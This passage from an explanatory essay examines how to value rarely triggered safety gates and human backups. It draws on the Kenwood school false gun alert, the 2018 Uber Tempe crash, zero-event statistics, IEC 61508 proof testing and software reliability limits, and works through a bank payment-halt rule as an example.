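Maryland's inspector general for education investigated what happened next, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings that November. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation arrived as a separate text, and the inspector general's office found that it was easy to overlook while zooming in on a phone. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff. By the time the principal noticed the cancellation,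 the police had cleared the school grounds.

The hand-over failed because the district had sent the principal a copy of the alert without a reliable way to withdraw it. Cancelling the alert closed the case in Omnilert but didn't stop anyone from phoning the police, so the review was only advisory for those calls. The precinct could have been a second check, because a member of the county police had helped to cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal's call. One call from the precinct to the district's safety office might have stopped the response.

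Principals may still need to call the police after a cancellation, because reviewers could cancel an alert about a real gun and a call could then save lives. A better remedy than barring such calls would be to make cancellations impossible to miss and give principals a quick way to dispute them. The district has told administrators to contact its safety or school directors directly if they have concerns. The inspector general recommended that staff view alerts in the Omnilert app instead of in text messages, that the district review how many people receive them, and that it hold training twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but investigators couldn't verify this because it supplied no attendance logs.

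Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. If *k* people receive each alert, and each has a probability *e* of overlooking the cancellation and setting off a police response, then *n* cancelled alerts will lead to about *nke* mistaken responses. If *e* is one in 10,000, then 2,000 cancelled alerts would lead to three mistaken responses with 15 recipients, or 0.6 with three recipients.

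Even small values of *e* matter because there are so many alerts. The district's staff have received thousands since 2023, at least about two a day, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Omnilert is therefore a working gate for the safety office but a reserve gate for the police.

The family of the student, who is Black, believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it detects objects and does not use race. That doesn't fully answer the family's concern, because such a detector could still make more mistakes about people with darker skin if the cameras capture them less clearly. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would test this. The student's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have alerted the police about white students, which concerns the principal's judgement rather than the software.

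### A human backup in Tempe

At Kenwood, the 19 minutes between the alert and the arrival of the police were enough time for several people to correct the mistake, but in a moving car there may be only a second or two. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its investigation of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

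The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then repeatedly switched between labels for her, such as "vehicle" and "other", and so couldn't predict her path. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. KPBS (2019) reports that the system recognised her as a bicycle moving into its path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to avoid her.

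Two automatic safeguards might still have reduced the harm. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking was disabled, as KQED reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings. Uber's own system was not designed to brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). It can be reasonable to restrict automatic braking, since a car that stops suddenly for a drifting plastic bag may cause a crash behind it. But the restriction left the human operator as the main safeguard.

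Much depended on timing. A car travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop.

- With 1.2 seconds left, the car is about 21 metres away. If its computer brakes immediately and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to bite, it hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph, a much more survivable speed than 40 mph.
- A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning at that point doesn't reach the brake before the impact.
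- With 5.6 seconds left, the car is about 100 metres away. The same driver can react and stop in about 50 metres.

A person was therefore a plausible backup in the first few seconds but not in the last one. The operator had to be watching the road already, but police found that she had been watching a television programme. She had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB, so this wasn't a lapse at the end of a long shift. As the experiments on idle monitors would suggest, an operator has little reason to keep watching the road when the car usually drives itself well.

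According to METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019), the NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and found that the pedestrian's impairment and her crossing outside a crosswalk had contributed. Uber relied on the operator as its backup, so it needed to check that she was paying attention. An alarm that sounded when her eyes left the road would have checked this continuously, much as a planted payment tests whether the duty officer answers.

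The emergency trigger also should not have required the system to recognise an imminent collision, because the changing labels were themselves a sign of danger. A car that slowed down whenever it couldn't classify an object near its path would have acted several seconds earlier, but would also have slowed unnecessarily more often. Slowing gently does little harm and is easy to reverse, so it could have a much lower threshold than an emergency stop.

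### Hindsight and selection

Each case shows that a particular failure is possible. The Kenwood case alone was enough to refute any assumption by the district that cancelling an alert would end the matter. But the cases don't show how often such failures happen, because that requires counting the times the gate worked or failed without causing harm.

The public hears about a tiny and unrepresentative share of those occasions. Kenwood became news because officers pointed guns at a boy, while the thousands of other alerts mostly went unnoticed. When a test driver is watching the road and brakes in time, there is no crash to report. Even if a gate handled 9,999 cases in 10,000 correctly, the published reports about it could consist entirely of failures. Operators, by contrast, select successes. OpenAI chose the two news reports it linked to, and Baltimore County's schools and police showed a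 councilman examples in which Omnilert had helped prevent "bad outcomes". Adding these successes to the known failures wouldn't produce a failure rate, because people picked both for their results.

Knowing the outcome also changes how the evidence looks. Someone who knows that the author of the June 2025 messages later killed eight people will find it hard to read them as the reviewers did, among many other disturbing conversations. In Tempe, 5.6 seconds seems ample once we know that the object was a woman with a bicycle. OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account has the same weakness, since the company made it after the attack, when any other answer would have been very hard to defend.

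OpenAI could reduce this problem with a blind review. It could mix the June 2025 file with several hundred others that its staff flagged around the same time, remove anything that identifies the users, and give the files to experts who don't know what happened afterwards. If the experts picked out this file and few others, the old threshold was probably too high. If they picked out half the files, or missed this one, they couldn't distinguish the future attacker from other users by the messages alone. The experts would need to have avoided news coverage of the messages, and such people will be harder to find as more articles are published.

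*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon made a similar request to Altman in March 2026, asking that OpenAI reassess whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to Canada's federal police. The reviewers would know about Tumbler Ridge and might refer too many messages. Even so, the number of extra referrals would give a first estimate of the burden of the new criteria, and following up on those users would begin to show how many were dangerous.

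An operator needs more of this evidence when the remedy is more burdensome. Making a cancellation replace the original alert on a principal's phone takes little effort, so it is worth doing after one failure, even a rare one. Lowering the threshold for police referrals affects everyone whose conversations resemble Van Rootselaar's, so OpenAI should first find out how many such people there are.

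## How to value a gate that has hardly ever fired

The owner of a gate that has never fired has no failures to investigate and no rescues to count. They have to judge the gate from the fact that it hasn't fired, from tests, and from an estimate of how often it will be needed.

### What silence proves

Suppose every week has the same probability *p* of containing a demand, independently of the other weeks, and *n* weeks pass without one. The chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

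(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who report operating on more than 30 patients without complications.

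The 29 weeks of ordinary data used to test DeXposure-Claw fall just short of that, so the exact formula is better. If none of those weeks had contained a demand, the upper bound would be 9.8% a week. A rate that high would produce about five demands a year, so half a year without one is weak evidence that demands are rare.

The bound also applies only to the rate of firings, because firings are all the log records. If the gate catches half of all demands, the bound on demands doubles to nearly 20% a week. If the gate doesn't work at all, the lack of firings puts no limit on the rate of demands.

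Weeks are rarely independent, which weakens the evidence further. A calm market tends to stay calm, so one quiet week makes another likely whatever the long-run rate. If conditions last for about a quarter at a time, 29 weeks amount to little more than two independent observations. The upper bound on the chance of at least one demand in a quarter is then 78%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem in safety monitors for self-driving cars, where persistent driving conditions can produce long runs without failure even in software that fails too often.

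### The yearly value

Silence can't settle whether to keep a gate, because the answer also depends on what the gate costs and what it would save. The yearly value is

*V* = *qdhB* − *F* − *U*,

where *q* is the number of demands a year, *d* the chance that the gate detects a demand, *h* the chance that a person then responds correctly and in time, and *B* the loss averted if both happen. *F* is the yearly cost of false triggers and *U* the yearly cost of upkeep.

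Suppose a bank has a rule that halts all outgoing payments when the day's totals look impossible. The bank expects to need the rule once in 50 years. The rule detects 90% of the cases where it is needed, staff respond properly to 70% of those detected, and each success averts a loss of €10 million. False triggers cost €20,000 a year and upkeep costs €50,000 a year. On average, the rule therefore averts €126,000 in losses a year and costs €70,000, for a net value of €56,000 a year.

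It breaks even when *qdhB* equals *F* + *U*, so the break-even demand rate is

*q* = (*F* + *U*)/(*dhB*) = 70,000/6,300,000,

or one demand in 90 years.

There is an 82% chance of seeing no demand in ten years, in which case the bank will have spent €700,000 and averted nothing. A manager who removed every gate that had seen no demand in ten years would remove this one about four times in five, even though it is worth having on the bank's own assumptions.

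This formula, like the cost rule for single payments, uses averages, so a bank that couldn't survive a €10 million loss may sensibly keep the escalation rule even if it falls somewhat below break-even.

### Which assumption matters most

The table shows the net value in thousands of euros a year when the demand rate and the human response vary and everything else stays the same.

| Chance of a right and timely response | One demand in 10 years | One in 50 years | One in 200 years | Break-even |
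|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 110 | −34 | −61 | One in 26 years |
| 50% | 380 | 20 | −48 | One in 64 years |
| 70% | 560 | 56 | −39 | One in 90 years |
| 90% | 740 | 92 | −30 | One in 116 years |

How well staff respond affects whether the rule is worth keeping only if demands come about 26 to 116 years apart. If a demand comes every 10 years, the rule pays for itself even with poor staff, and if one comes every 200 years, it loses money even with excellent staff. At one demand in 50 years, the rule is worth keeping as long as staff get at least 39% of cases right.

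The bank can measure the response with drills, and probably should, because experiments on people who are rarely called on suggest that 90% is optimistic. Drills can't measure the demand rate, which matters most, so it remains the number the bank knows least about.

### Estimating a rate from no events

Using the rule of three to set the demand rate can overstate a safeguard's value, even though an upper bound seems cautious. If the bank had only 29 quiet weeks of data and used the bound of five demands a year, it would value its rule at €32 million a year. It could use the same method to justify almost any newly installed safeguard. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

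Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the bound, though meant to be cautious, can understate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000, and using that figure would give her a less than 2% chance of having the disorder. The three researchers instead combined the record with what experts knew about the test and estimated an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000. This made her chance 5.3%, about three times as high.

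A decision based on average costs should therefore use the average of the plausible rates, weighted by how plausible each one is. When no event has occurred, that average depends heavily on the starting assumption. Statisticians have several standard ones that are meant to express ignorance. After 29 weeks without an event, three of them give averages of 1.7, 0.9 and 0 demands a year. The bank's rule would then be worth €10.5 million, €5.4 million and minus €70,000 a year, respectively.

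The bank needs evidence from other banks. Suppose 20 similar banks recorded a total of four such events in ten years. That is 200 bank-years, so the estimated rate is one event in 50 years, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 20 to one in 183. The break-even rate of one in 90 lies inside this interval, so the case for the rule is good but not overwhelming. Ten more quiet years at one bank would only change the estimate from one in 50 to about one in 53.

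Where no such records exist, analysts can use other methods. Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened* summarises a 2011 article by Raymond Freeman that gives 13 ways to assign a frequency to a disaster that hasn't happened yet. With that many methods, a bank can probably find one that gives the answer it wants, so it should choose the method before it calculates the value.

### How engineers assess idle equipment

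Chemical plants have shutdown valves that may stay open for years and must close when something goes wrong. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for automatic protection systems, engineers rate such low-demand equipment by its average probability of failure on demand.

Let μ be the yearly rate of dangerous faults that stay hidden until somebody tests the valve, and *T* the number of years between tests. If *t* years have passed since the last test, the chance that the valve has already failed is about μ*t*. This rises steadily from 0 to μ*T* and then drops back to 0 when engineers test the valve and repair any fault. The average is therefore

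μ*T*/2.

If a valve has 0.02 hidden failures a year, the average probability that it will not work when the plant needs it is 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.05 with tests every five years.

The standard groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 runs from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 runs from 0.0001 to 0.00001. Testing the valve every five years puts it in level 1, and testing it every year brings it to the edge of level 2. To qualify for a level, a system must also meet the standard's requirements for redundancy and for how engineers design it.

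The same formula can tell the bank how often to test its rule. Suppose the 90% detection rate assumes that the equipment works, so that hidden faults reduce it further. Yearly tests instead of five-yearly ones would then avert about €5,000 more in losses a year. If a test costs *c* and a working rule averts *A* a year, the total cost of tests and hidden faults is lowest at an interval of

*T* = √(2*c*/(μ*A*)).

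At €2,000 a test, that is about 15 months.

A full test of a valve means shutting down the plant, so engineers often move the valve only part of the way. This finds some faults, such as a valve that has stuck, but not others, such as one that no longer seals. The bank's equivalent would be a planted payment file that checks the score and the hold without calling anyone. If this covers 60% of faults and the bank does it monthly, with a full test every five years, the average probability of failure is

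0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.0008 ≈ 0.02.

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 40% of faults that the monthly test can't reveal. Testing more often would therefore achieve almost nothing, while a more complete test would help a lot. Partial tests also carry a risk, because a mistake during one can shut down the plant or, in the bank's case, stop real payments.

### What carries over to scores and people

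The engineers' formula suits the parts of a gate that either work or don't. An expired password, a disconnected queue or an old telephone number can disable a gate without anyone noticing, but a test will reveal the fault. But software often breaks when somebody changes it, rather than at a steady rate, so the bank should test after every update as well as on a schedule.

A learned score can get worse without breaking. If it detects 90% of demands at first and loses five percentage points a year as payments change, it will detect 65% after five years. An extreme test case might still trigger the gate every time, so the bank would need recent, less obvious cases to notice the decline. Passing a test also doesn't restore the score to its original condition, whereas a repair can restore a valve.

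People also differ from valves because a drill gives them practice, which changes the performance it measures. Staff leave too, so a 70% success rate from last year's drills may mean little if half the team has changed since.

Backups can make the same mistakes as each other, just as a trigger can make the same mistakes as the model. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites experiments in which different teams wrote separate versions of a program. Combining the versions improved reliability much less than it would have if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose 10% of demands are hard, and each of two detectors misses a random 10% of those and none of the rest. Each detector misses 1% of all demands, and both miss the same demand in 1 of every 1,000 cases, ten times the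 rate of 1 in 10,000 that independent failures would give.

Cases that are hard for the bank's score may also be hard for its staff. A fraudulent payment file that barely triggers the rule may look plausible to the person who reads it. So the 70% in the value formula should come from drills that include borderline cases as well as blatant ones.

A valve also has a limited number of ways to fail, and engineers know most of them from other valves. Planted cases, like injected faults, can't cover a new kind of theft.

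### Simulating rare events

If real demands are too rare to count, the bank could simulate them, but a plain simulation needs about 100/*p* runs to estimate a probability *p* with a standard error of 10% of *p*. That is 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million event.

Importance sampling reduces this number by deliberately making disasters common in the simulation and then correcting for it. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability density of a situation *x* under the model of normal operation, and *g*(*x*) its density in the distorted simulation. After *N* runs, the estimate is

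*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) *f*(*xᵢ*)/*g*(*xᵢ*),

where *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if run *i* ends in disaster and 0 otherwise. If the distortion makes a particular disaster a thousand times as likely, each occurrence counts as only a thousandth. The two effects cancel on average, so the estimate is right if the model is right. The distorted simulation must be able to produce every disaster that the model allows, since it would otherwise leave some out of the total.

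For example, suppose the bank assumes that the total error in a day's payments follows a normal distribution, and that a disaster occurs when the error exceeds 4.75 standard deviations. The probability of a disaster is then about one in a million a day, or one disaster every 2,700 years. If the bank draws its simulated errors from a distribution centred on 4.75 instead of 0, half of the runs end in disaster, and about 540 runs are enough to estimate the probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

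The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed model. If the true standard deviation is 25% larger than the bank thinks, the disaster will happen about once in 38 years, which is well above the break-even rate instead of far below it. The simulation would still give an estimate of once in 2,700 years, with the same 10% error.

Salako and Muhammad point out that methods like this typically need detailed data or a validated model. The bank's model covers the accumulation of small errors but not a clerk sending the same payment file twice, and that kind of mistake may be why the bank wants the rule. Importance sampling is probably more useful for comparing two thresholds under the same model than for establishing how often demands occur.

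### The limits of proof by testing

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much anyone can prove about very reliable software before using it. Their main example was the requirement that some aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and the assessor starts with no idea what the rate is. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

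*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, an assessor would need to have already watched it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

An assessor with other grounds for confidence could manage with less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini found those grounds weak too. If a development method has produced eight successes in eight projects, an assessor with no earlier opinion should give the ninth a 90% chance of success, which is far too low. A mathematical proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining different kinds of evidence helps, though not by the several orders of magnitude needed. Littlewood and Strigini suggested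 designing the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They cited British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

For a reserve gate, each planted case is a trial, so the rule of three applies again. The bank would need 299 planted cases without a miss, or 25 years of monthly tests, to show with 95% confidence that its rule misses fewer than 1% of demands. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases.

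The bank has little reason to try. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would be worth €12,600 a year, and going from 99% to 99.99% only about €1,400 more. Littlewood and Strigini's limit is a serious obstacle for a reactor, where one miss could be catastrophic, but not for most gates on payments. The bank would gain more, €18,000, by improving its staff's response from 70% to 80%.

Replying to later debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) maintained that their message was still valid. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what can be proved depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a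 proposed British reactor was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundredth of the rate allowed for Sizewell B about 20 years earlier.

Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults, and others have used the 1993 paper to defend certifying software without probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They think a calculation is useful even when it reveals limited grounds for confidence. They also object to treating compliance with recommended practices as proof of a particular failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

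Two more recent papers by Salako and Zhao, both from 2022, examine the assumption that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures could make reliability claims dangerously optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that an assessor who doubts independence may have to become less confident as successful tests accumulate. Reliable software would produce a very long run of successes, but so would tests that are too easy or a test oracle that misses failures.

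The effect is milder if the software might be perfect. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that it has no faults, and φ the initial confidence that test results are positively correlated. After endless successes, the confidence that the assessor can safely claim approaches roughly

θ/(θ + φ).

If θ is 70% and φ is 10%, the limit is 87.5%, however many tests the software passes.

Salako and Zhao also found that a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence than none, which makes sense if isolated failures show that the tests can find faults. The bank should therefore make some of its planted cases hard enough for the rule to miss occasionally. It should also vary them, because catching 50 copies of the same file would show little more than catching one.

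### When the arithmetic could justify anything

A small probability multiplied by a large enough loss can make almost any safeguard look worthwhile. If the bank's rule guarded against an event expected once in 10,000 years, a claimed loss of just over €1.1 billion would be enough to justify its costs, and nobody could check either number. A department could use the same argument to propose ten gates, each for a different imagined disaster.

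This is a good objection to using the value formula alone. The remedy is to make the gate's owner commit to figures that other people can challenge:

| What the owner must state | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Demand rate and source | One in 50 years, from four events in 200 bank-years; plausible range one in 20 to one in 183 |
| Break-even figure | One demand in 90 years |
| Test record | A full test every 15 months and after each software change, with every miss and false trigger |
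| Condition for removal | The pooled demand rate falls below one in 90 years, staff still respond correctly in under 39% of drills after retraining, or another check makes the rule redundant |

The demand rate needs a source because it is the easiest number to invent. People who distrust that source can still use the break-even figure, because they only have to agree on whether the rate is above or below one demand in 90 years. For the 10,000-year disaster, there would be no events to cite and no realistic way to collect any, which is a reason to reject the proposal or require a much cheaper gate.

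The test record should keep misses and false triggers separate. Salako and Muhammad calculated how much error-free operation a monitor needs to regain an assessor's confidence after a single failure. In one scenario, assessors who distinguished the two types of failure needed about a thousand times as much error-free operation as those who lumped them together. The record should also explain how the bank decided that a firing was justified. The disputes over aircraft "saves" showed that a good outcome doesn't prove the gate was needed.

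A condition for removing the rule has to be one that could realistically be met. At a single bank, it would take 160 more years without a demand to lower the estimate from one demand in 50 years to one in 90. If all 20 banks pool their records, eight years without a demand at any of them are enough. When the condition is met, the bank could first stop the rule from blocking payments but log the ones it would have stopped for a while, which would make the decision easier to reverse.

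A gate may also not be worth its cost if it duplicates other checks. If another check would stop 80% of the same disasters, the gate is needed only once in 250 years and loses about €45,000 a year. Requiring owners to count only the losses that other checks would miss prevents them from crediting the same €10 million to ten gates.

The same reasoning applies to rare harms that the gate could cause. If a mistaken halt at the worst possible moment would cost €5 million, and the bank expects one every 100 years, that adds €50,000 to the gate's expected yearly cost and leaves a net value of €6,000. An owner who counts the rare disasters a gate could prevent but only its routine costs will overvalue it.

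When the plausible range for the demand rate includes the break-even rate, as it does here, gathering better statistics may take decades, and cutting costs is faster. If the bank could run its rule for €34,000 a year instead of €70,000, the break-even rate would be one demand in 185 years. That is just below the plausible range, so the rule would be worth keeping at any demand rate within that range.
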